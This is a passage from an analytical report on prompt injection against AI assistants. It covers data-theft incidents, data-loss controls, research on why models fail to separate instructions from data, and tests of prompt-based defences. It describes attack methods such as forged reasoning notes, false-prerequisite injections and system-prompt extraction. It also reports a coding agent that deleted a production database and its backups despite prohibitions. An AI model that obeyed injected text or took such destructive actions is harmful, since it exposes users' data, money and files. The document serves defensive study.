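The best evidence of real use comes from ordinary job applications. Search Engine Journal reported that applicants had hidden instructions in their CVs, hoping to influence a recruiter's software. These cases show that people without special skills attempt indirect injection, though these applicants wanted interviews rather than data.

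The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. Microsoft made a statement about EchoLeak, and the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, where Microsoft could look for traces. An organisation that lost data through ShadowLeak would probably never have known, because the request left from OpenAI's servers and the user saw nothing unusual. It is therefore reasonable to treat theft by these routes as proven possible, though how often it happens is unknown.

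### Conventional fixes

Someone who relies on data controls can reply that most of the repairs were conventional. Microsoft and OpenAI restricted which links their products would show or open, much as companies have long restricted their staff's web traffic. None of these restrictions required the model to get better at telling instructions from data. The calendar flaw also depended on how widely companies shared new events, and stricter settings could have kept the summary from the attacker.

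Microsoft has since extended its data loss prevention software to cover what Copilot reads. Microsoft (2025) announced a rule that stops Copilot from processing emails that have sensitivity labels and were sent in 2025 or later. The rule protects an email only if somebody has labelled it, and Copilot can no longer help with the emails the rule covers.

A newer rule lets administrators keep emails from outside senders, which could carry injected prompts, away from Copilot, which then answers from the company's internal data (Microsoft, 2026). Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) connects the rule to EchoLeak and stresses that Copilot works as the signed-in user, so an attack on an executive could reach everything that executive can open.

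Microsoft had announced a similar control in April 2025, three months after Aim Labs reported EchoLeak. In the announcement, reproduced in D365 Hub's *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (2025), Microsoft promised "deterministic protection" against injections from unfamiliar domains, meaning that ordinary code enforces the rule with the same result whatever an email contains. According to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the newer rule is off by default, and Microsoft has scheduled its general release for February 2027.

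The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, which is a good argument for data protection. But the manager in the salary case gets much of her mail from suppliers and customers, and an assistant that can't read it can't summarise her morning's messages. The rule also identifies outside mail by the sender's domain, so an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account could still send an injection from inside the company. And because the rule applies only to email, it doesn't cover shared files or prepared links.

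The fixes for these attacks also call for caution, because each one blocked a known route and researchers then found another to the same data. Radware reported ZombieAgent less than two months after OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak. SearchLeak followed Reprompt within about five months, and Miggo's calendar attack came after SafeBreach's. Broader restrictions, such as the ban on opening most links from emails, should hold up better than rules against a particular way of writing an address, but they also limit the assistant more.

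Narrower permissions limit the loss whichever route the attacker finds. Ravia notes that EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including files retrieved for the employee and the whole chat history. Radware recommends separate accounts for reading and for acting, so that the part of an assistant that reads a stranger's email can't also send anything out. This restricts what a program may do after reading a file, in addition to the usual limits on who may see it.

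Data controls can keep data out of an injection's reach and block many of the routes through which data can leak. But the data an assistant needs for its task remain exposed when the assistant must also read untrusted content and has some way to pass information on.

### Harm without a leak

An attack can do harm without stealing data. Radware showed that a poisoned memory could alter the medical history ChatGPT had stored about a user, leading it to give her misleading and harmful medical advice. Leak prevention software would not detect this, because no confidential data leaves the system. Miggo's attack also put a false event in the victim's calendar, which would have been a nuisance even if the attacker could not read the event.

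Agents that write software can do more damage. The Hacker News describes a flaw in the programming tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that could let an indirect injection run the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. The attack tampered with the settings that ordinary commands depend on, so a command the programmer had approved could do something she hadn't agreed to. Code that runs with her permissions can usually delete or change her files as well as copy them.

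A company with good backups can recover most deleted files, as long as the assistant can't access the backups. Otherwise, an injection might delete them too. Altered records are harder to repair, because somebody first has to notice the change. An integrity check will show that a record has changed, but if the assistant used an authorised account, the edit will look like any other.

Data controls are even less suited to preventing fraudulent payments. Suppose the manager's assistant can also pay invoices, and the stranger's email contains a false invoice with instructions to pay it. The assistant sends the bank an ordinary payment order containing only the details the bank needs, and the stranger gets the money without needing the salary file. Encrypting the company's files, collecting less data or labelling it correctly would not prevent this. A backup would restore the company's accounting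 records but would not recover the money. Controls that finance departments used long before AI assistants, such as a spending limit or a second person's approval, could stop the payment.

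## Why a language model cannot guarantee the separation of instructions from data

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google closed the routes that researchers had found, but none of them could promise that its model would ignore instructions in a stranger's text. There are two reasons for this, which people often confuse. The first is that a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, and nothing in its construction forces it to treat them differently. The second is that anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can read them, but nobody can work out from them what the model will do with an input that hasn't been tried.

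Opacity and the mixing of instructions with data can occur independently. An old website can be open to SQL injection even though any programmer can read its code, and a model with a separate channel for data could still be opaque.

### One sequence of tokens

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the token's vector, a long list of numbers that represents it, in a table. The table holds only one vector per token, so the word "send" has the same vector whether the developer wrote it in the system prompt or a stranger wrote it in an email. The layers of the model, which is a kind of network called a transformer, then combine information from across the sequence, and the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

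Applications show who wrote what by putting different markers before the system prompt, the user's message and a tool's output. But the markers are tokens too, and they go through the same embedding table and layers as the words around them. They affect which text the model follows only because its training included many examples in which following the text after one marker was right and following the text after another was wrong. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes the security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan as saying that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

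Attackers can write their own copies of the markers that separate instructions from data in a prompt. Developers can largely prevent this by reserving the marker tokens, so that outside text never produces them. A few lines of ordinary code could then identify exactly which words in the prompt came from outside. The prompt therefore contains the information needed to separate instructions from data, but nothing guarantees that the model will use it.

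Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured models' internal activity to see which role each piece of text appeared to have. They found that style often counted for more than the role marker. The models represented text that sounded like a user as a user's text, even when the marker identified it as a tool's output. Swapping the markers made almost no difference, according to *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, an MIT Technology Review article about the work.

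The researchers used this to build an attack. Many models write notes to themselves before they answer, so the researchers forged such notes and placed them in user prompts and tool outputs. About 60% of these attacks succeeded, on models where attacks otherwise almost never did. The researchers also reworded the forgeries so that they no longer sounded like a model's notes, a change that a human reader would barely notice. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

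These figures show that the marker is one piece of evidence among several, and that an attacker controls some of the others. They come from models released in 2025, mostly OpenAI's, and don't indicate how often an attack on a current product would work. Cui and Ye say they have since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### The comparison with SQL

Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, but they can't solve prompt injection in the same way.

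Suppose a website looks up customers by name. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap for the name, rather than joining the visitor's text to the command. The database engine works out the command's structure while the gap is still empty. It receives the visitor's text separately and only compares it with the names on file. If the visitor types a command, the engine looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to anticipate particular attacks, because the engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command.

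A database distinguishes instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses. Some processors make a similar distinction by tagging areas of memory with their purpose. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction and that there is only ever the "next token". He describes detectors, special training and markers as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that doesn't have it. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects some risk to remain however well developers do their work. He advises limiting the damage a confused model can do.

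A parameterised query works because nobody ever wants a customer's name to be a command, so the database can safely ignore the name's meaning. An assistant that summarises an email, however, has to understand it, including any requests it contains. If a supplier asks for payment by Friday, the assistant should mention the request in the summary without acting on it. But if the user says "do what Anna asks in her email", the assistant should act on Anna's request.

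The history of SQL injection isn't entirely reassuring either. The attack is nearly 30 years old, and David C dates its peak to around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches, even though the flaw had a known cure.

### Measuring the separation

Separation can also be a matter of degree, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then take a short extra instruction *x* and compare what the model does when *x* is in the data with what it does when *x* is in the instruction:

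separation(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

Here *D* measures how much the two sets of possible outputs differ, and the average runs over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that joins its two inputs scores zero because it behaves the same way in both cases, while one that never acts on its data behaves differently and gets a high score.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs, so the researchers use a simpler test. In one example, the task is to decide whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative. The extra instruction is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question. The practical separation score covers only the questions a model answers when they are part of the instruction, and is the share of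 these it leaves unanswered when they are part of the data. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions in the instruction, and still answers 60 of those 80 in the data, its separation score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Its utility score, the share answered in the instruction, is 80%.

The researchers ran 9,160 such tests on nine models. Without special measures, separation ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it carried out nearly four-fifths of the instructions it should have treated as data. The table gives the averages for the seven non-OpenAI models, with three attempted remedies.

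| Approach | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompt that explains which part is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly solved the problem by this measure, but it also made the models worse at following instructions they should have followed. Llama-2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. A suitable prompt raised GPT-4's separation to 95.3% and also raised its utility. Zverev and colleagues treat that result with caution because GPT-4 had helped to write the test. Even with the prompt, GPT-4 carried out hundreds of instructions in the data.

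The models tested are old. The questions in the data are harmless and appear in the part of the prompt where a user normally makes requests, so a model trained to be helpful might reasonably answer them. In that respect the scores exaggerate the problem. But the questions weren't designed to deceive the models, and a determined attacker would do more than insert a harmless question.

Larger models tended to score worse than smaller ones in the same family, possibly because they are better at doing two tasks at once. Zverev and colleagues conjectured that size alone wouldn't fix the problem and that a solution would probably need a new architecture. They acknowledged that experiments cannot prove that existing techniques cannot separate instructions from data.

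### Building the separation into the model

A year later, some of the same researchers tried a new architecture in *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which changes the step at which tokens become vectors. Tokens in the instruction keep their usual vectors. For tokens in the data, the model splits the usual vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "send" therefore has one vector in an instruction and another in data. The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model needs some further training to work with it.

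The application decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from. An email program, for example, can treat the contents of every email as data, and nothing a sender writes can prevent those tokens from being rotated. ASIDE therefore resembles a processor's memory tags much more closely than a marker in the prompt does.

The researchers tested six models with between 7 and 13 billion weights. For comparison, they trained ordinary versions on the same examples, with markers around the data and a prompt explaining them. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness. It also reduced the success rate of indirect injections, although the training included no attacks. On one set of attacks hidden in ordinary text, the average rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell only from 45% to 36%, and two of the Llama models each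 did slightly worse with ASIDE on one set of indirect attacks. ASIDE helped less against direct injection, and on one of the four tests it did not help.

A success rate of 4.9% is a real improvement, but it falls well short of the protection a parameterised query gives. The rotation guarantees that the model receives a correct label for every token, but there is no guarantee that the later layers will use the label correctly, because the model still learns how to do that from examples. A database engine running a parameterised query has no later stage that could execute the customer's name as a command.

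ASIDE also assumes that someone knows in advance which text is instruction and which is data. Its tests cover only single exchanges, where this is clear. An agent works through many steps and reads its own earlier output. Its summary of a stranger's email is its own writing, but may contain the stranger's instruction. If an application labels the agent's earlier output as data, the agent might not follow its own plans, but if the application labels that output as instruction, the agent might do what the stranger wanted.

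In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang et al. (2025) altered the numbers that give a transformer each token's position in the sequence, so that they also mark where one role ends and another begins. This helped models learn the difference between roles instead of relying on superficial clues. As with ASIDE, the model still has to learn how to respond to the built-in signal.

### Opacity and the limits of testing

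A reviewer can check whether ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data by reading its code. If a bank's software uses a parameterised query to look up customers, the reviewer knows that no customer's name will run as a command, without testing any. The code that runs a language model can also be reviewed, but it would be the same for a model that resisted every injection and one that followed them all. Those models would differ in their weights, which no programmer wrote, and a reviewer can't identify which weights make a model ignore instructions in emails.

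Formal verification goes further than code review by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Researchers have done this for small neural networks, proving for instance that slight changes to the pixels of a particular image won't alter how a network classifies it. But the calculations grow very quickly with the size of the network, and nobody has come close to such a proof for a large language model's response to arbitrary text.

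Even with unlimited computing power, verifiers would need a precise statement of what to prove. They couldn't use "The model never follows instructions in the data", because the user may have asked the model to do what Anna wants. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) similarly argues that mathematics can show the limits of a policy but can't determine the social norm that makes an action appropriate.

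That leaves testing, which can cover only a tiny part of what a model might receive. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 500 sequences of just 100 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible emails to test them all.

Testing ordinary software has the same difficulty, but a tester can often see from the code that similar inputs will have similar results. That assumption is much less safe for language models. Ye and colleagues cut the success rate of their attack by a factor of six with rewording that a human would hardly have noticed, and an attacker can look for changes that increase it.

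Even a perfect test result therefore leaves room for successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But attackers repeat what works instead of choosing at random, so the actual rate could be higher.

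Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, offers a partial way round this. Researchers can train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise when the model is treating text as an instruction. The ASIDE paper reports that in an ordinary Llama model, the signal for "instruction" was wrongly active on 39% of the tokens in planted instructions, compared with 15% under ASIDE. Giving the planted instructions unrotated vectors, with nothing else changed, made an ASIDE model follow them almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement.

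Ye and colleagues could similarly predict from internal activity whether an attack was likely to succeed, before the model produced any tokens. So interpretability can show why a model followed a particular injection, and it can give a warning while the model is reading one. It can't yet list the inputs on which the model will go wrong, or show that there are none. The classifier also learned from examples and may fail on text unlike them.

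### What the impossibility arguments prove

In July 2026 Schneier wrote that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but that developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security, 2026). A reader objected that the paper he linked to in support was about jailbreaks and didn't prove the claim. The reader thought it plausible that models which take in a single undifferentiated sequence could always be confused to some extent, but saw no reason why this had to be true of other architectures.

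Several proofs and arguments published in 2026 bear on this, and they establish different things. The best known is by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who drew on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of systems with a finite number of rules. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make an AI system disregard its rules. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and that Vassilev compares them to flaws in ordinary software that only their discoverer knows about.

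The reader's objection about jailbreaks has some force against a result of this kind. A user attempting a jailbreak can write the whole message, but the stranger in the salary case controls only one email, with the developer's rules and the manager's request around it. Even if some prompt would defeat the model, it doesn't follow that the stranger can complete such a prompt by writing only the email. He may well be able to, but that needs a separate argument.

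Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, address prompt injection directly. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. The answer depends on how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap. Statisticians measure this by the total variation distance, *TV*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If half of the text is trusted, the lowest possible error rate is

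(1 − *TV*) / 2

At a distance of 0.98, for example, even the best possible method would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and Lohani conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process both kinds of text through shared representations without enforced separation.

Pant and Lohani's mathematics is sound, but their result depends heavily on how much instructions and data overlap. In the ASIDE models, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy immediately after the rotation, so there was no measurable overlap at that point. The result doesn't rule out designs like this. But the ASIDE models still followed some injections, so a guarantee requires more than knowing where text came from.

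*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper, a program that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, can't do all three of these things: leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar rewrites to similar prompts, and make every output safe. A safe prompt can be altered little by little until it becomes dangerous. A wrapper that does the first two things leaves the prompt unchanged up to the border between safe and dangerous. Since its rewrites can't suddenly jump, it must also leave the prompt on the border unchanged. Just past the border it can make only small changes, which won't be sufficient if the danger rises quickly enough.

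This result is elegant but narrow. The paper excludes systems that may reject inputs, such as a detector that blocks suspicious emails, whose behaviour jumps from letting text through to refusing it. Text also has no intermediate steps between one word and the next, so the paper extends a model's observed behaviour to a continuous space. This makes it harder to judge what the result means for actual prompts.

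The most troublesome argument for an office assistant concerns false claims rather than tokens. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* considers an attacker who makes a false statement that, if true, would justify the action the attacker wants. Suppose an email to the manager says that the company's auditors have a new address and are waiting for the salary file. The assistant should send the file only if this is true. But the email is the same in both cases, so a fixed policy will either fall for the fraud or refuse the real auditors.

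Perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't solve this, because the false address is data and the assistant would be using it as data. A way to check the address would help, such as telephoning the auditors on a number the company already has. Whether an agent faces two situations it can't tell apart depends on what it can verify, so the paper doesn't claim that this will always happen.

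Schneier's claim is well supported if it means that nobody can give a guarantee for current models, but it remains unproven as a claim about every possible design. His own earlier statements were more limited. In 2024 he predicted that "some AI researcher will figure out how to separate the data and control paths" (quoted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*). He and Raghavan also wrote in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026).

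Researchers closer to the experiments also differ. Ye sees "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who admires the role confusion paper, says the leading models are now much harder to inject, but doubts whether this will be enough for highly sensitive uses. The two views are compatible because, even if some attack always exists, successful attacks may be rare and hard to find, and none of these proofs establishes how common they are.

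### The comparison with a human clerk

Someone might reply that companies have never had such a guarantee about their staff. Nobody can examine a clerk's brain and predict how she will respond to a letter she hasn't been tested on. Offices still employ clerks, even though fraudsters deceive them every day. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand a proof about a model that nobody would demand about a person.

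This is right about guarantees. The false message from the auditors could fool a careful clerk for the same reason it could fool the assistant, and the remedy for both is to check through another channel. It also suggests that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as the company sets things up so that one mistake isn't a disaster.

The comparison is weaker for the mistakes themselves. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a hypothetical drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would comply, because workers know that customers order food and managers give instructions about cash, and no wording of an order could make them confuse the two.

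A human clerk also knows which thoughts are her own. Cui points out that a person can feel her mouth moving when she speaks, whereas a model has only the text. A fraudster can forge a letter from the clerk's employer, but he can't insert a sentence into her reasoning that she mistakes for her own conclusion. Ye and colleagues used forged notes to do roughly that to the models.

An attacker can also practise on his own account, as with ShadowLeak. A version of the attack that succeeds there has a fair chance of working on every other customer's assistant that uses the same model, until the developer changes the model. By contrast, a fraudster who tries fifteen versions of the same story on one clerk will probably make her suspicious, and what works on her may not work on her colleague.

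The model has one advantage over a clerk, in that a company can test it more thoroughly than most clerks would tolerate. Before the model handles any real messages, the company can send it thousands of hostile emails, record every response and repeat the test after each update.

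## Using written prompts as security rules

A developer can put security rules in an AI assistant's system prompt, much as a company tells a clerk what she may not do with the salary file. The prompt could say that the assistant must never send personnel data outside the company and must ignore any instructions it finds in emails. Prompt engineering is the writing and testing of such text.

### The case for prompt engineering

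Most companies rent their model from a supplier and can't retrain it, but they can edit the system prompt in a few minutes. The new wording takes effect the next time the application calls the model, so they can test it the same day. A prompt can also supply facts that the supplier couldn't have trained into the model, such as which of the company's documents are confidential.

There is good evidence that wording matters. A suitable prompt greatly improved GPT-4's score in Zverev and colleagues' separation tests. *SecureForge* (2026) used automatic search to improve the system prompts of models that write software, and reduced security flaws in their code by up to 48%. That result concerns accidental flaws rather than injected instructions, but it shows that a better prompt can make a model's work safer.

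IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026), a comment piece featuring the South African researcher Jacqui Muller, recommends teaching prompt engineering to software engineers and security staff alongside secure coding. It cites an OpenAI finding that the company's models were over a hundred times less likely to break into computer infrastructure during security evaluations when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. The figure measures the combined effect of the prompt and the software, so it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

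### Secrets and access rules in the system prompt

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against putting a database password in the system prompt, even if the assistant needs to query the database, because anyone who extracts the prompt can then use the password without going through the assistant. According to the entry, developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control.

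Hiding the prompt more carefully would not solve the problem, because a user can get the model to disregard a rule without reading it. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt limits a customer's transactions to $5,000 a day. A customer could exceed the limit by persuading the model to ignore it, unless the bank's payment server also checks it. With that check in place, a customer who reads the prompt learns only a number he could probably have found in the terms and conditions. OWASP therefore sees leaving authorisation checks to the model as the main risk, and disclosure of the wording as secondary.

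Attackers can also work out many of the rules without seeing them, by sending the assistant various requests and noting which ones it refuses. Knowing the rules helps them plan an attack. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids external links and code execution, then writes an injection to get around those rules.

Sometimes the application itself exposes the system prompt, so a user doesn't have to trick the model or even send it a message. In July 2026 a public database of software flaws listed one in Open WebUI, a program that organisations use to give their staff access to language models. When an ordinary user logged in, the program requested a list of available models, and the server's reply included the system prompts that administrators had written for those models (OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026)).

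### Stronger wording and longer attacks

Writing "never" in a system prompt adds a few tokens to the model's input. Those tokens make the forbidden action less likely, but no other part of the system prevents it. The action can happen even without an attacker. IT-Online reported that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS, although its instructions explicitly prohibited destructive actions.

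In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) measured how much protection stronger wording gives against attacks. They tested a coding assistant that passes parts of its work to sub-agents. They compared a version with no special security guidelines to one with about 500 tokens of them, roughly a page, which applied to every sub-agent. The researchers ran more than 150 single-message attacks and 32 that continued over several messages.

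With the stronger prompt, the share of single-message attacks that succeeded fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, a large improvement for a page of text. Multi-message attacks succeeded in 24 of the 32 scenarios (75%) before the change and 15 (46.88%) after it. Attackers who got past the stronger prompt also needed more effort and more messages.

Many of the remaining attacks disguised the harmful request as part of the assistant's normal work. Security guidelines can require a coding assistant to refuse suspicious requests, but they can't forbid it to write and run code, since that is its job. Roshan and Nagesh conclude that defenders need to analyse what an agent does as it works, as well as filter what it reads.

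The multi-message figure is given to two decimal places but comes from only 32 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample, 15 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 65%. The choice of attacks also matters. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, found that attacks using forged receipts caused 1 forbidden transfer in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-message attempts. Other kinds of attack gained little or nothing from the extra messages. A different set of 32 conversations might therefore have given Roshan and Nagesh a quite different result.

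The single-message figure doesn't measure the full risk in the salary case, because a stranger who sends one email can send another tomorrow. An agent that browses the web may also read an attacker's text several times during one task, as Copilot could in the Reprompt attack.

### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported a test of prompts against an attacker that learned from its failures (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). They put three invented secrets in a system prompt: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. They gave the prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. A second copy of Gemini sent ten messages per round to try to extract the secrets. It could choose from more than 40 strategies, and after each round it rewrote its most successful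 messages and tried again.

A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret in the reply added 0.3, and the assistant's name and longer passages from the prompt made up the rest. The researchers treated a score of 0.9 as a critical leak. The table shows how long each of the nine configurations lasted.

| Configuration | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 or earlier |
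| Filter and detector for incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's message | 84 |
| Written ranking, with the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | Never, in 5,000 attacks |
| Output filter alone | Never, in 500 rounds |
| Everything combined | Never, in 500 rounds |

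The written ranking consisted of labels in the prompt, which is different from training a model to rank instructions. Written rules delayed the attacker, in the best case for more than 2,700 messages, and a company that watches its traffic might well block an account before then. But the delay makes short tests misleading. After 25 rounds, none of the defences that relied on written rules had leaked all the secrets, and the one that lasted longest had leaked only a fragment of the prompt. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round.

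The rules often failed because the attacker found a request they didn't clearly cover. For example, the model had instructions not to reveal the secrets, so the attacker gave it a programming task that required using the secrets. In other cases, the attacker buried the rules under a large amount of plausible text.

The output filter was the only defence that prevented every leak in the tests on its own. It is ordinary code that compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if it contains pieces of the prompt. The attacker could affect what the model wrote, but not how the filter checked it. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that included the filter three times each and found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

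The score of zero is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring program, much like the filter, looked for exact matches. If the model had paraphrased its instructions or written a secret in code, the reply could have passed through the filter and the scoring program wouldn't have counted it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The test shows that the filter reliably blocked exact copies, whatever the attacker wrote, but not that the attacker learned nothing.

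The test also understates the value of written rules in one respect. The paper concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but when the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the highest score was 0.1. Each secret counts for 0.3, so no secret leaked word for word. The combination also included another filter and a detector, so the result wasn't due to the rules alone, but the defences worked much better together than any of them did separately.

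Other models also revealed their secrets when they had no added defence, even with their normal safety settings on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to release all three secrets in one reply. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's better result may mean that it was harder to deceive or that it was a less effective attacker.

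Keeping planted secrets is a narrow task because the application can search for the exact strings, and no user should ever receive them. Salaries are different because the assistant must be able to give them to the manager but not to the stranger. Blocking them everywhere would make the assistant useless for her pay review, so a filter would also have to check where the text was going. A filter that looks for secrets would not stop a fraudulent payment, which contains none. The test also covered only direct injection, whereas the stranger uses indirect injection.

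Six of the paper's seven authors have addresses at Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends its product. The paper's most useful advice, which doesn't require buying anything, is to keep the password in the code that runs the database tool. The model then only requests a tool call, so it has no password to leak.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer can try to make it clearer which text the rules apply to, rather than add more rules. At Microsoft, Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the application marks or changes the outside text before the model reads it. The system prompt explains the change and forbids the model to follow instructions in that text.

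The simplest method, delimiting, puts a special symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so every part of the document is marked. Encoding converts the whole document into another notation, such as base64, which represents data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. A capable model can still read the encoded text, but it looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

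The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing injections. Each injection tried to make the model answer with a single keyword instead of doing its task, and the attack success rate is the share of documents for which this worked. The rate was about 60% on GPT-3.5-Turbo without a defence. A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. In the summarisation tests, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

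Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding for the most capable models and at least datamarking for the others.

They advised against using delimiters in practice, because an attacker who learns the symbols can forge them. They wrote that developers should assume the attacker has the entire system prompt. An application can address this by choosing a new random delimiter for each call. If it picks *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing the delimiter. With 50 possible characters and a five-character delimiter, the chance is about 1 in 312 million.

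The encoding also has to be one that an attacker can't exploit. A cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet would be a bad choice, because applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker could encode his instructions in advance, and the application would convert them back into plain English.

A secret marker prevents forgery, but many injections don't need to forge anything. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a version of spotlighting with delimiters and a technique called prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. The researchers then used a program that repeatedly altered its attacks and kept the ones that came closest to working. Its success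 rate was above 95% against both defences.

People also defeated both defences, with 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching in an online competition with more than 500 participants. One attack the search program found against sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, and may make the false step seem more urgent. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

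These results don't refute everything in the Microsoft paper, because the later test used delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised developers to avoid. Its success rates don't apply directly to datamarking with random markers or to encoding. But there is little reason to expect those methods to stop an attack like the false prerequisite. They mark outside text more clearly, but the attack, like the false message from the auditors, can work even when the model correctly identifies the text as external. *PARSE* (2026) similarly notes that spotlighting is free and works against obvious injections, but provides no signal when an injection imitates the document around it.

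Google DeepMind found similar results with a wider range of defences. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against fixed examples. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. This is a problem for anyone relying on written rules, because the ability that makes a model follow the developer's rules can also make it follow instructions from a stranger.

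Markers are still in use. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent tests into injection tests, includes spotlighting with a random delimiter among its defences. It notes that spotlighting neither inspects the text nor blocks any action. *LTBD* (2026) also trains models to recognise particular markers. When attackers forged the markers, their success rate was at most 0.48% on the three models tested. But the training had included examples of the same forgeries, and *LTBD* attributes the result to more than the presence of markers in the text.

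### Vague instructions

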